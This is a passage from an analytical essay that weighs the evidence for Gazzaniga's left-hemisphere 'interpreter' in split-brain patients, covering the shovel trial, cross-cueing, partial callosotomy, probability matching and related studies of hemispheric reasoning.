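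A double dissociation deals with this problem by adding a second patient with the opposite pattern. The classic example comes from two nineteenth-century physicians. Paul Broca's patients had lost most of their speech but could still understand what people said, while Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but incoherently and could not understand speech. If speaking were simply the harder task, damage should never take away understanding and leave fluent speech. Since each ability can fail while the other largely survives, they probably depend on at least partly different mechanisms, and post-mortems did find the damage in different places. The inference is strong but not conclusive, because damage to different parts of one interconnected system can sometimes produce opposite patterns.

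To separate explaining from speaking in this way, researchers would need one patient who can talk but not explain and another who can explain but not talk. The second may be possible to find. At New York University, Gazzaniga and his student Andrea Velletri Glass worked with patients who had global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and language comprehension. The patients learned artificial symbols for objects and actions, from a system David Premack had developed for chimpanzees, and used them to describe what an experimenter was doing. They were describing actions rather than explaining them, but similar symbols might let such a patient indicate a cause.

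The essay includes no patient who had lost the ability to explain while keeping speech. The closest case is a hypothetical patient who, Gazzaniga writes, "would choose not to interpret" his behaviour because of some overriding psychological structure, but that patient would be declining to explain, not unable to. Even a real pair of patients would only show that explanation is separate from speech. Showing that it is separate from general reasoning would take another pair, one who can reason but not explain and one who can explain but does badly at other reasoning. It is not obvious that the second kind of patient is possible.

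### What the shovel trial can support

Even without an interpreter, a left hemisphere that could talk, see and reason could easily have produced P.S.'s sentence from the claw, the two chosen cards and ordinary knowledge about chicken sheds.

The reply is therefore about as likely without an interpreter as with one. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is close to one, so the reply hardly changes the odds. Someone who thought a dedicated system unlikely before hearing about the chicken shed should still think so afterwards.

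The trial also gives no evidence for any of the four readings of "dedicated". Nobody heard the right hemisphere's explanation, so the trial can't show that only the left hemisphere explains or that the left is better at it. P.S. did no comparison task that might have shown that the system was idle when he wasn't explaining, and he had not lost the ability to explain.

At most, the trial supports the claim that whatever controls speech can invent a cause for an action it did not start. One reply can't establish how readily this happens. But the result still counts against the common assumption that people who sincerely give a reason for what they have just done must know why they did it.

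A story in Gazzaniga's essay illustrates the difficulty. He and the psychologist George Miller once followed Mr. C., a New York executive diagnosed with global aphasia after a fall, to a brain scan. The technician asked him to move onto the trolley and asked more than once whether he was comfortable. Mr. C. answered "Yes, sir" each time, and the technician concluded that there was nothing wrong with him. Gazzaniga then asked Mr. C. whether he was the King of Siam. "Yes, sir," he said. The technician's questions could not show whether Mr. C. understood them, because he would have given the same answers either way. Asking P.S. why he had pointed to the shovel is a weak test for an interpreter for the same reason.

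## Did the speaking hemisphere really lack the cause?

P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed counts as an invented reason only if his left hemisphere had no access to the snow scene. Textbooks make this look certain because they describe the left hand acting on a picture that the speaking hemisphere has no information about. De Haan and colleagues describe a recorded demonstration in which a patient called Joe was shown the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand. His comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

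In 2017, a group led by Yair Pinto at the University of Amsterdam reported that some patients don't fit this pattern. If the group is right, these patients can speak about some of what reaches the right hemisphere, and the first two premises of Gazzaniga's argument need to be re-examined.

### Two patients who could answer with either hand or aloud

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum had been completely cut. Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, gives their initials as D.D.C. and D.D.V. and notes that both had surgery decades earlier. The five experiments all followed a similar design, according to Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we’re going to have to re-write the textbooks*. In some trials, a shape or picture appeared on one side of a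 screen, and the patient had to report where or what it was, either aloud or by pointing. In others, shapes or pictures appeared on both sides at once, and the patient had to compare them.

The patients failed the comparisons, as split-brain patients usually do. But they always knew when something had appeared, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance anywhere in the visual field. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or by speaking.

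The side on which the picture appeared still mattered a great deal. De Haan and colleagues describe a patient who was much better at matching a picture to a sample when it appeared on the left, and much better at matching it to a word when it appeared on the right, as one would expect if the right hemisphere handled the left-side pictures and the left hemisphere the right-side ones. Yet the patient was still better at matching to a sample on the left when answering aloud or with the right hand, which the left hemisphere is supposed to control.

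Pinto and colleagues also asked the patients how confident they were. How the patients answered made no difference even on trials where their confidence was high, which the researchers took as a sign that the patients had consciously seen the stimuli. They concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme defended the same view in a review, *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017).

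The confidence ratings may be too weak to support this conclusion. In a later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, D.D.C. was very poor at matching two stimuli on opposite sides but felt very confident that he was doing well. His confidence might still track what he sees when he judges a single stimulus, but it clearly doesn't always. Both patients also told Pinto's group that they saw the whole scene, controlled their whole bodies and felt as unified as before the operation. Neuroskeptic suggests being skeptical of these reports. A talking left hemisphere would probably say the same thing whether or not there was a second perceiver in the same head.

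Gazzaniga's argument depends less on how many minds P.S. had than on what information was available to his speech. He might have had two minds, one of which passed the other a hint about the snow, or a single mind that could not put the snow into words.

### Three routes for shared information

Volz and Gazzaniga replied to Pinto's group in a 2017 review and again, with two colleagues, in the letter *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018). In the letter, they largely accept what the patients did but dispute that it requires a single conscious mind. They offer three other explanations, which may all be partly true.

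Information may cross between the hemispheres through connections below the cortex, which the operation leaves intact. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. In 1968, Colwyn Trevarthen concluded from work on split-brain monkeys that midbrain pathways might carry the location of objects across. These pathways seem to carry some things much better than others. De Haan and colleagues report that patients can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended, and whether two dots on opposite sides flashed together or in a sequence that looks like movement. Most of them cannot say whether two pictures on opposite sides show the same object.

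A second explanation is that each hemisphere can move the hand on its own side well enough to point, so the hemisphere that saw the picture can answer with either hand without any information crossing between the hemispheres. The evidence for this is incomplete, as the report on J.W.'s button presses showed, and this explanation can't account for spoken answers.

The remaining explanation is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through outward signs, such as a movement the other can see or feel. Even an eye or face movement too small for an observer to see might let the left hemisphere work out where something had appeared.

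The best example comes from L.B., whom Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard tested in about 1971. They flashed digits from 2 to 9 in his left visual field, and he named them accurately, but his response time rose linearly with the size of the digit. L.B. explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". His left hemisphere apparently ran through the candidates until a signal from the right hemisphere stopped it. In a simpler version with only two possible numbers, L.B. and another patient, C.C., took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to name a number on the left than one on the right. Volz and colleagues say nobody knows whether the signal to stop was a faint muscle movement or passed inside the brain. If it passed inside the brain, the most famous case of cross-cueing doesn't strictly count as cross-cueing.

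Response times should help to decide between these explanations. When D.D.C. and D.D.V. pointed to a location, Pinto's group found no significant difference in speed between crossed and uncrossed trials, and argued that cross-cueing would have been slower. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had practised cross-cueing for many years, since anyone who drives or walks through a crowd needs information about an obstacle on one side to reach both hemispheres quickly. This is possible, but if practised cross-cueing can be as fast as ordinary perception, it is hard to see what response time would count against it. Midbrain transfer or same-side control of the hand explains the lack of a significant difference more simply.

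Neither side has the most useful measurement, which is how long patients took to answer aloud. Same-side control does not help a patient speak, so a delay in spoken answers would have been the clearest sign that information had taken an indirect route. Volz and colleagues point out that Pinto's group did not report response times for those experiments.

Volz and colleagues write that on crossed trials the patient could report a stimulus's location but not its identity, while Pinto and colleagues write that the patient also identified stimuli well above chance. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a person choosing from a short list can score well above chance with very little information. L.B. could name the digits partly because he knew that every answer lay between 2 and 9.

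Pinto, de Haan, Volz, Hillyard and others agreed in a joint 2020 review that the evidence was insufficient to settle whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They did agree that every patient tested could report, even aloud, that something had appeared and where, whichever side it was on. They also proposed a test that would avoid the problem of shared hands. A patient would freely choose one of four options and imagine a scene representing it, while researchers used a scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately, on the reasoning that two independent agents should not keep making the same choice.

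Volz and colleagues still think that the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. They cite a 1994 experiment in which patients found a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were spread over both sides as when they were all on one side, which suggests that the two hemispheres were searching at the same time. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were spread out. This is good evidence that the hemispheres perceive separately, but it doesn't show how much the left one can learn afterwards.

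### The bow and the arrow

Sometimes the hemispheres appear to have shared information when they haven't. Gazzaniga and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one of J.W.'s hemispheres and "arrow" to the other, then asked him to draw what he had seen. He drew a bow and arrow. It looked as though his brain had combined the two words into a single idea, which one hemisphere had then drawn.

A drawing of a bow with an arrow could not show whether the patient had combined the two words, because two hemispheres taking turns with the pencil, each adding its own item, could produce the same picture. Gazzaniga and Kingstone therefore needed words whose combined meaning looks nothing like its parts. For "sky" and "scraper", as Gazzaniga recounts in Scientific American, the patient drew a sky over a comb-like scraper, not a tall building. For "hot" and "dog", according to Volz and colleagues, J.W.'s left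 hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and he never drew a hot dog.

If neither hemisphere could combine two words into a compound, the failure with "sky" and "scraper" would not be evidence about the effect of the cut. To rule this out, the researchers flashed "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere alone. The left hand drew a rifle, not an arm on fire, so one hemisphere could combine two words when it received both. Gazzaniga concluded that the bow and arrow had come together "on the paper, not in the brain".

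J.W. drew both the fire and the dog with his left hand, although only his left hemisphere had received "dog". Volz and colleagues infer that his left hemisphere took control of his left hand. The word might instead have crossed to the right hemisphere without combining with anything there, but that seems less likely. Bekir and colleagues describe a different version of the test, in which the left hand draws only a fire and the patient says he saw only "dog". If that is the usual result, J.W.'s left hemisphere may have been unusually good at controlling the left hand.

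The same reasoning helps explain the trial in which J.W.'s right hand picked out the pink bottle. All the pictures showed bottles, so he needed only the word "pink" to choose. His right hemisphere, which had received that word, could have made the choice alone, since either hemisphere can guide pointing. His left hemisphere would then have seen his finger land on a pink bottle and had to explain why without having received the word.

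### A centimetre of surviving fibres

Premise 2 also depends on whether the surgeon cut all the fibres. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) reports brain-imaging results from the new group of callosotomy patients. The researchers measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different regions rises and falls together. In patients with a complete cut, the usual links between the hemispheres were widely disrupted. Patients with some fibres left kept widespread links and showed no signs of disconnection in their behaviour, even when only about a centimetre of the splenium remained.

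*New findings in split-brain science*, the university's news release (Fernandez, 2025), announced that minimal connections "can unify consciousness". That goes further than the study's results, which were measurements of connectivity and behaviour. But the results do matter for the older cases. If one small strip can keep the hemispheres working together, a surgeon's 1976 note that he had cut the whole callosum isn't enough to establish that P.S.'s hemispheres were disconnected.

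What the patients could report is more direct evidence than a scan. P.S. could not name words flashed on his left, whereas B.T., the German patient who kept about a centimetre of his corpus callosum, could report what he saw on either side. So even if a modern scan of P.S. had shown surviving fibres, he had no working connection like B.T.'s.

B.T. might have had partial transfer between his hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues review earlier patients who kept only part of the splenium, some of whom could transfer some kinds of information but not others. One of them, D.B., named 75% of the objects placed in her left hand, although the original report had classed her as disconnected on that test. Bekir and colleagues suggest that a remnant may need to reach a certain size before it restores full transfer, or that the brain may need years to make use of it. B.T. had years to adapt before his tests,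 whereas some of the earlier patients were tested within six months.

The new patients also show limits to what the pathways below the cortex can do. All four German patients still had these pathways, but only B.T. behaved as if his hemispheres were connected. In an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's meeting (2025), researchers simulated cuts to the callosum in models of healthy brains and similarly found that the remaining connections could not sustain widespread communication between the hemispheres. However, a patient doesn't need widespread communication to get a hint. De Haan and colleagues mention a patient who still had normal links between at least two pairs of matching regions, even though all the major connections between the cortices had been cut.

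Bekir and colleagues go further, saying they found no behavioural evidence of the unity that Pinto's group reported. Their tests were too short to support this strongly. N.R. named three of the five objects placed in his left hand. With a guessing rate of 20%, that narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.058), so they counted him as performing at chance. A patient could transfer quite a lot of information between the hemispheres and still fail a five-trial test. In their visual test, patients had to say how many fingers the examiner was holding up, not just whether a hand was there. T.J.'s poor score at locating touches across her hands is harder to dismiss, since she had 30 tries.

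The two groups' results may differ because they tested patients at different stages. The three Germans with complete cuts had their surgery between six months and just under three years before testing, and Pinto's patients had theirs decades before. Jarrett raises the possibility that the original split is real but temporary. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients may communicate poorly between hemispheres at first and then learn to use whatever routes remain.

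### Whether these patients can stand for anyone else

The evidence on both sides of this dispute comes from very few patients. In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto said that he planned to study more patients to see whether his findings would hold, and that such patients were "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

Premises 1 and 2 concern what happened in one person's brain on one trial, so they don't require the patient to be typical, and results from other patients can't settle them. Decades after his operation, D.D.C. could say where a shape had appeared, but it doesn't follow that P.S. could have done so in the 1970s. The researchers published P.S.'s replies within about two years of his surgery, so he had much less time to learn subtle cues than Pinto's patients did. This makes premise 2 more plausible for him than for them.

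P.S.'s unusual right hemisphere makes premise 2 somewhat less plausible. It understood spoken questions, presumably including "why?", so it had more chance than most right hemispheres to signal that an answer was wrong, perhaps with a frown. MacKay and MacKay found that another patient, Joe, could do something like this deliberately. They flashed a digit on his left and taught him a game in which he guessed the digit aloud and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. De Haan and colleagues caution that Joe may have known the answer and merely found it hard to say. Nobody has reported P.S.'s left hand correcting his account of the shovel.

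P.S.'s early seizures might explain why his right hemisphere had so much language, since a young brain can reorganise after damage. Kathleen Baynes studied another unusual patient, a left-handed woman who spoke from her left hemisphere but could write only from her right. Gazzaniga describes her case in Scientific American and warns that "even extrapolating between people can be dangerous".

This is a serious problem for generalising from P.S. to everyone. The written-command trials only work in patients whose right hemisphere can read, so the best evidence for the interpreter comes from the people whose brains are least likely to be organised like other people's. We can't tell from their replies how often a more typical left hemisphere would invent a reason.

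### What P.S. should have said

P.S.'s left hemisphere probably lacked the full cause of his choice. If it had known that he chose the shovel because of the snow, he would have said so, unless he was lying, and he also failed to name words shown on his left. Cross-cueing could not easily have supplied the answer. L.B. could count through eight digits until one stood out, but P.S. had no short list of pictures to run through. His right hemisphere could have drawn his attention to the shovel card, but his left hemisphere could already see it.

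Now suppose that the speaking hemisphere knew nothing about the picture on the left, not even that one had appeared. The chicken shed is then a rather good inference from incomplete evidence. As far as P.S. could tell, he had seen one picture, a claw, and been asked to find what went with it. He had picked two cards, so both must go with the claw, and a shovel is useful around chickens.

A vague cue might have told P.S. that something had flashed on the left, but not what it was. According to de Haan and colleagues, every patient tested has been able to tell at least this much. Without knowing anything about snow, P.S. could then have said that the chicken went with the claw and that the shovel probably went with whatever was on the other side. He might even have guessed snow from the shovel. If he had this cue, his actual reply was worse reasoning than if he had none, because he ignored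 a second picture that he knew about. But the claw appeared at the same moment, and it may have held his attention so that he missed the flash on the left. Pinto's group tested detection with a picture on only one side, which is easier.

A cue might also have carried some of the picture's meaning or mood. Something like this seems to have happened with V.P. and the film of the fire, and with the patient who was shown the swastika. Neither could identify what had appeared, but their answers matched its mood. If a sense of cold or winter had reached P.S.'s left hemisphere, he might have talked about clearing a path, but nothing in his answer about the shed suggests winter.

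His reply is therefore consistent with a left hemisphere that did not know what the picture showed. That is enough for premise 2 if "no access to the cause" means not knowing what the picture showed, but the reply doesn't show whether he knew there had been a picture. Premise 1 is also fairly safe, because a left hemisphere that knew nothing about the snow had little reason to choose a shovel.

The difference between no cue and a vague one matters more for the written commands. If P.S. noticed a flash on the left just before he stood up, he had a strong hint that he was following a command, and he ignored it in his answer about stretching.

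Researchers could separate these possibilities in a living patient. They could ask whether anything had appeared on the left before asking why the left hand had chosen its card, and they could include trials with nothing on the left for comparison. They could also slow the patient down. In *Visual integration across fixation*, D.D.C. combined information from the two sides when the task forced him to work one step at a time. P.S. reportedly answered at once. If a patient stopped inventing reasons after an experimenter took him slowly through each side of the screen, then his left hemisphere could have obtained at least part of the cause and had answered without waiting for it.

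## Is the left hemisphere better at explaining, or only at speaking?

J.W. saw a bell tower on his left and then, with his left hand, picked out a bell from pictures of four musical instruments. Paul Corballis recounts in *Visuospatial processing and the right-hemisphere interpreter* (2003) that J.W. explained his choice by saying he "must have heard" a bell as he came to the lab. J.W. went further than P.S. had with the shovel by supplying a past event as well as a reason. He may have been guessing, since people say "must have" when they are working something out. Whether or not he was guessing, the experimenters heard only from his left hemisphere.

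According to Premise 4, an explanation like this takes more than the ability to speak. If so, the left hemisphere should still do better than the right when both answer by pointing or pressing a button.

Gazzaniga's own group ran most of these comparisons, largely with the patients J.W. and V.P., so even where several studies agree, their findings may not hold for other split-brain patients.

### A match and a log

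Gazzaniga and Smylie published the most direct test in 1984. They showed two patients a pair of objects on one side of the screen, and each patient used the hand on that side to point to a picture of what the objects would produce together. For a match and a log, Marinsek and colleagues give the choices as a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette. A patient who only looked for something associated with one of the objects could easily pick the woodpile, which goes with the log, or the cigarette, which goes with the match. Only the bonfire requires both objects and some knowledge of what one does to the other.

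The left hemispheres could work out what would happen when someone put two things together, such as a match and a log, but the right hemispheres could not, whether the experimenters used pictures or words. Both right hemispheres had large vocabularies, so they presumably recognised the match and the log. Their difficulty was apparently in inferring the result.

This is better evidence for premise 4 than any spoken reply, because nobody had to speak. But the right hemispheres might have failed for reasons unrelated to causes, such as trouble keeping two objects in mind or understanding the task. The drawing experiments offer a partial answer. J.W.'s right hemisphere could turn "fire" and "arm" into a drawing of a rifle, but "firearm" is a familiar word that he may have retrieved without working anything out. A stricter control would use equally hard pairs with a non-causal answer, such as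 an object between the two in size.

How much the failure matters also depends on what else these right hemispheres could do, which researchers had debated in *American Psychologist* the year before. Gazzaniga claimed that right-hemisphere language was rare among split-brain patients, and that a disconnected right hemisphere without language might think less well than a chimpanzee. Jerre Levy and Eran Zaidel, who had both worked with the California patients, disagreed. Levy pointed to tasks that need thought but no speech, on which the right hemisphere outperformed the left. Zaidel argued that several kinds of evidence supported more right-hemisphere language than Gazzaniga allowed.

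The case for an interpreter is stronger if Gazzaniga's critics were right that a disconnected right hemisphere can think competently, because its failure with the match and the log would then suggest a specific difficulty with causes. If it is bad at almost everything, that failure is weak evidence about its causal reasoning. Twenty years later, Corballis took a position between Gazzaniga and his critics, describing patients' right hemispheres as seriously impaired at problem solving and many other mental activities but better than the left at several visual tasks.

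### Guessing where the next shape will appear

In the match-and-log task, a hemisphere that didn't understand the question would look the same as one that couldn't reason about causes. Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga (2000) used a guessing game that largely avoids this problem, because the hemisphere that does less thinking can get the higher score. On each trial the patient guesses whether something will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. The order is random, but one position comes up more often.

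Suppose a light comes on at the top 75% of the time and at the bottom 25% of the time. Most people will guess "top" on about 75% of trials, which psychologists call frequency matching. They will be right on about 75% of the trials when the light is at the top and about 25% of the trials when it is at the bottom, or about 62.5% overall. They would be right about 75% of the time if they always guessed "top."

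More generally, if a player guesses "top" on a fraction *q* of trials, and his guesses have no connection with the actual order, his expected score is

0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) = 0.25 + 0.5*q*.

The score rises steadily with *q*, so the best policy is to guess "top" every time, which psychologists call maximising. *Brain activations associated with probability matching* (Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up with healthy volunteers, reports that other species consistently maximise. It also summarises the result from the two split-brain patients, in whom the left hemisphere matched the frequencies and the right hemisphere maximised. The right hemisphere was therefore using the better policy.

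Wolford, Miller and Gazzaniga took the left hemisphere's matching as a sign that it was looking for a pattern. Someone who thinks the sequence follows a rule won't settle for being wrong a quarter of the time. He might try "three tops, then a bottom", then something more complicated when that fails. Any rule that fits what he has seen so far must put the light at the top about three times in four, so he guesses "top" about 75% of the time whichever rule he is trying.

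Other evidence supports this reading. Miller and colleagues' volunteers consistently said afterwards that they had been searching for a pattern. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people switched from matching to maximising while doing a hard memory task. This makes sense if searching for a pattern requires remembering the last several trials.

Still, a player can match the frequencies without any hypothesis. Someone who repeats whatever came up last will also guess "top" 75% of the time and be right 62.5% of the time. Researchers could detect this policy from the order of the guesses, but not from the overall percentage. The right hemisphere could also get its better score without understanding probability, by sticking with the button that had been right most often.

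A later experiment makes it harder to treat probability matching as a sign of a left-hemisphere interpreter. In *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005) had one split-brain patient guess which of two types of face would appear. They found that this time the right hemisphere, which is usually better with faces, matched its guesses to how often each type appeared, and the left did not.

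If frequency matching is evidence of an interpreter, this patient seems to have had one in each hemisphere. Miller and colleagues write that the interpreter might operate in both hemispheres, depending on the material. A simpler possibility is that each hemisphere looks for patterns in whatever it perceives well. The face experiment calls for caution because it involved only one patient, though the original result came from only two.

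### Recognising scenes that never appeared

Phelps and Gazzaniga (1992) showed split-brain patients a set of scenes with a common theme and later tested each hemisphere's memory of them. The left hemisphere falsely recognised new scenes that fitted the theme, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. Metcalfe, Funnell and Gazzaniga (1995) found much the same. According to Corballis's summary of both studies, the right hemisphere was no more likely to accept a new item related to the old ones than an unrelated one.

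On Gazzaniga's account, the interpreter had turned the scenes into a story, and the left hemisphere then remembered the story. If the scenes had shown a man getting ready for work, a new picture of him brushing his teeth would seem familiar because it fits the story. These studies have an advantage over the match-and-log task because the right hemisphere did better than the left, so the difference can't be due to the right hemisphere being too weak to do the task.

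But the left hemisphere may simply have kept less visual detail. Corballis and his colleagues gave split-brain patients two tasks with the same stimuli. The two hemispheres did about equally well at matching the stimuli by identity, but the right did significantly better at matching them by spatial arrangement. It was also better at telling an image from its mirror image and at noticing small differences in the angle of a line.

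If the left hemisphere remembers "a man in a bathroom" but not how the bathroom looked, it will probably accept another picture of a man in a bathroom as one it has already seen. It could make that mistake without explaining anything, so the memory studies are weaker evidence for premise 4 than the match and the log, although they better address the concern about general ability.

### Seeing a cause and working one out

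People sometimes seem to see a cause directly. When one ball rolls into another and the second moves off at once, the first seems to have knocked it away. The impression weakens if the second ball moves only after a short delay. Working out which of two switches controls a lamp is different, because a person has to compare what happened on several occasions.

Roser and colleagues (2005) tested causal inference and perceptual judgement in two split-brain patients. According to Marinsek and colleagues, the left hemisphere could use evidence to work out what caused what, while the right hemisphere was skilled at the perceptual judgements.

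Goel's *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* (2015) describes the same experiment differently. Goel says the left hemisphere was very good at simple "billiard ball causation" and the right was necessary for more complex relationships in space and time. Marinsek and colleagues' version is probably more reliable, because it keeps Roser's distinction between perceiving a cause and inferring one. In both accounts, each hemisphere had its own strength.

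That makes this experiment the best support for premise 4. The right hemispheres could judge causes in the perceptual task, so a general failure to understand questions about causes can't easily explain why they did badly at inference. But a left hemisphere that was better at every kind of reasoning would have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that its advantage is specific to causal inference.

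Corballis argues that the right hemisphere has its own visual interpreter. The image on the retina is flat and could come from many arrangements of objects, so the brain has to infer which one is there. He and his colleagues tested two patients with a pair of illusions. In one, most people see a white square lying on top of four black circles, and its edges seem visible even where none are drawn. Both hemispheres could see that square. In the other, the square seems to lie behind a surface with four holes in it, so the viewer has to infer the hidden edges. The right hemisphere was considerably better at this one.

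Another experiment used a line that appears all at once but seems to shoot out from one end. A dot flashed at one end just beforehand could produce this illusion in either hemisphere. When there was a dot at each end and one matched the line's colour or width, the line seemed to grow from the matching dot, and this effect was stronger in the right hemisphere. Corballis takes this result, which came from a single patient, to mean that a mechanism in the right hemisphere works out where the motion probably came from.

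Corballis accepts Gazzaniga's left-hemisphere interpreter and proposes a right-hemisphere counterpart, but the comparison creates a problem for Gazzaniga. If a system counts as an interpreter because it goes beyond the evidence to find the likely cause, then both hemispheres have one. If it must also give reasons for what the person has done, then seeing a hidden square doesn't count, but neither does looking for patterns in the random lights of the guessing game. It is hard to define "interpreter" so that the guessing game supports one in the left hemisphere but the illusions don't support one in the right.

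### Forming hypotheses and rejecting them

Marinsek and colleagues combined the split-brain results with studies of brain damage, delusions and healthy people. They propose that the left hemisphere tends to form hypotheses and the right tends to reject those that conflict with the evidence. They expect exceptions, so they aren't claiming that either process happens on only one side. Wafa (2026) also assigns the updating of models of the world to the right hemisphere in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a broad theory of consciousness.

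If the proposal is right, P.S. may have given his false answer about the chicken shed partly because his right hemisphere could no longer correct it. The left hemisphere would still be better at coming up with explanations.

Some of the evidence comes from people with right-hemisphere damage. Brownell and colleagues gave such patients two sentences that made sense together, one of which suggested a wrong interpretation when read alone. The patients drew fewer correct conclusions than the controls, especially when the misleading sentence came first. They seem to have formed an interpretation early and then failed to revise it. Because the study compared them with controls, it doesn't show whether left-hemisphere damage would have had the same effect.

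A planning study that Goel describes includes that comparison. Patients with damage to either the left or the right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, planned a trip to Italy. Those with right-sided damage produced worse plans than the others and committed to poor solutions very early. In an earlier case, a 57-year-old architect treated for a right frontal tumour had to design a new lab space. He could still talk skilfully about architecture, but he just arranged the furniture and quickly settled on a design, while another architect began with abstract questions, such as how people would move around.

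These results support the idea that the right hemisphere helps people avoid settling on an idea too early, but they don't show that it does so by rejecting hypotheses. Goel thinks the right prefrontal cortex keeps a problem open, and even makes it vaguer, so that a person can consider more possibilities. Someone who never thinks of an alternative might hand in the same bad plan as someone who thinks of one but fails to drop the first idea.

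#### Judging people by results

Marinsek and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of moral judgement led by Michael Miller. It included three patients with a complete callosotomy, three with only the front of the corpus callosum cut, and 22 healthy people. They judged stories in which a character's intentions didn't always match the outcome, as when someone tries to poison a colleague but gives her harmless sugar by mistake. Most people condemn the attempted poisoning, but all six patients judged mainly by the outcome.

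Marinsek and colleagues suggest that the left hemisphere formed a quick judgement from the first facts about the danger and then failed to revise it after learning what the character intended. But the patients answered aloud, so there was no right-hemisphere judgement to compare with the left's. Three of them also still had the back of the callosum, and such patients usually show little sign of disconnection. Miller's team had a different explanation, that moral judgement depends on right-hemisphere regions that help people work out what others believe. In that case the left hemisphere lacked information about intentions, rather than having it and failing to revise its judgement.

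#### Does Zambia have a flag?

Deglin and Kinsbourne (1996) tested patients receiving electroconvulsive therapy, which treats psychiatric illness by passing a current through the brain. Each patient solved the same problems once before treatment, once after the treatment had suppressed the left hemisphere, and once after it had suppressed the right. In one problem, patients had to decide whether Zambia has a flag, given that every state has a flag and that Zambia is a state.

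With the right hemisphere suppressed, one patient said that each state has a flag, so Zambia has one too. With the left suppressed, the same patient asked, "how can I know whether it has a flag or not?" In general, when the right hemisphere was suppressed, patients followed the logic even if it contradicted what they believed, and they answered faster and more confidently than before treatment. When the left was suppressed, they relied on what they knew about the world. If the premises were unfamiliar or false, they questioned the premises or refused to answer.

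Marinsek and colleagues think this illustrates their proposal well. Comparing each patient with themselves rules out many differences between people as explanations. But the patient who asked about Zambia was talking while the left hemisphere was supposedly suppressed. Since the left hemisphere controls speech in most people, the suppression was probably incomplete.

The task also measures something different from explaining. A person who refuses to reason from an unfamiliar premise may be able to reason but unwilling to take the experimenter's word for it. And the patient who gave the logical answer was drawing a conclusion from facts in the question, whereas P.S. had to find a cause for something that had already happened.

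#### The magnetic-stimulation results

Two studies by Tsujii and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs a small area of cortex with magnetic pulses, on people's left or right inferior frontal cortex. The participants then did a reasoning task in which logic conflicted with belief. For example, "all mammals can walk" and "whales are mammals" together imply that whales can walk, but people are reluctant to accept the argument as valid because they know the conclusion is false. Psychologists call this belief bias.

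Tsujii and colleagues found that disturbing the right hemisphere increased belief bias, while disturbing the left eliminated it. If the right hemisphere brings in knowledge of the world and the left follows the logic, disturbing the right should have reduced the bias.

Marinsek and colleagues call this the strongest evidence against their proposal. They suggest that the right hemisphere may also suppress information irrelevant to the problem, including beliefs. This would fit Tsujii's results, but it weakens the theory. The right hemisphere would be responsible both for relying on beliefs in the Zambia problem and for ignoring them in this one, and the proposal doesn't predict when each will happen. Marinsek and colleagues also suggest that the pulses may not have affected the brain as intended.

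Goel's account fits the stimulation results better. He thinks the left prefrontal cortex relies on familiar connections of meaning, and that people need the right prefrontal cortex when those connections lead to the wrong answer. Disturbing the right side should then worsen belief bias, as it did. Electroconvulsive therapy also affects much of a hemisphere, whereas magnetic stimulation affects a small area. One region on the right might restrain beliefs while others supply them. In that case, "the right hemisphere rejects hypotheses" is too coarse to be very useful.

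#### Why split-brain patients aren't delusional

If the right hemisphere rejects bad explanations, disconnecting it from the left should leave people with beliefs they can't correct. Yet split-brain patients don't develop delusions. Marinsek and colleagues answer with Max Coltheart's theory that a delusion requires both a strange experience that calls for an explanation and a failure to reject a bad explanation. They suggest that split-brain patients fail to reject bad explanations but don't have the strange experience.

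This is hard to reconcile with the conflicts some patients had with their left hands after surgery. Such conflicts would seem strange enough to need explaining, but the patients don't seem to have developed fixed beliefs that the hand belonged to someone else. Marinsek and colleagues' other suggestion, that the left hemisphere can evaluate hypotheses to some extent by itself, is more plausible. V.P.'s tentative guesses about why she was frightened also suggest that a disconnected left hemisphere can avoid settling on a conclusion.

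### What brain scans add

If the interpreter is a left-hemisphere system that everyone has, brain scans might show it at work in healthy people. Miller and colleagues looked for it by scanning 22 volunteers during the guessing game. The volunteers pressed a button to guess whether a shape would appear at the top or bottom of the screen, and it appeared at the top on a random 70% of trials. In other blocks, they only reported where a shape had just appeared. Eighteen of the 22 guessed "top" about as often as the shape appeared there, and the other four guessed "top" at least 92% of the time.

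The researchers expected guessing to produce more activity on the left, but among the 18 matchers the activity was mostly on the right. The researchers also compared four regions on the right with the corresponding regions on the left and found significantly more activity on the right. Many imaging studies skip this direct comparison. If a region passes the threshold for significance on one side and its counterpart narrowly misses it, the map will look lopsided even if the two sides barely differ.

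Miller and colleagues suspected that the right-sided activity came from remembering where recent shapes had appeared. To check, they gave some volunteers a harder comparison task in which they had to report where the shape had appeared three trials earlier. When the researchers compared guessing with this task in ten of the matchers, all the original differences disappeared. The right-sided activity therefore probably reflected memory rather than a right-hemisphere interpreter.

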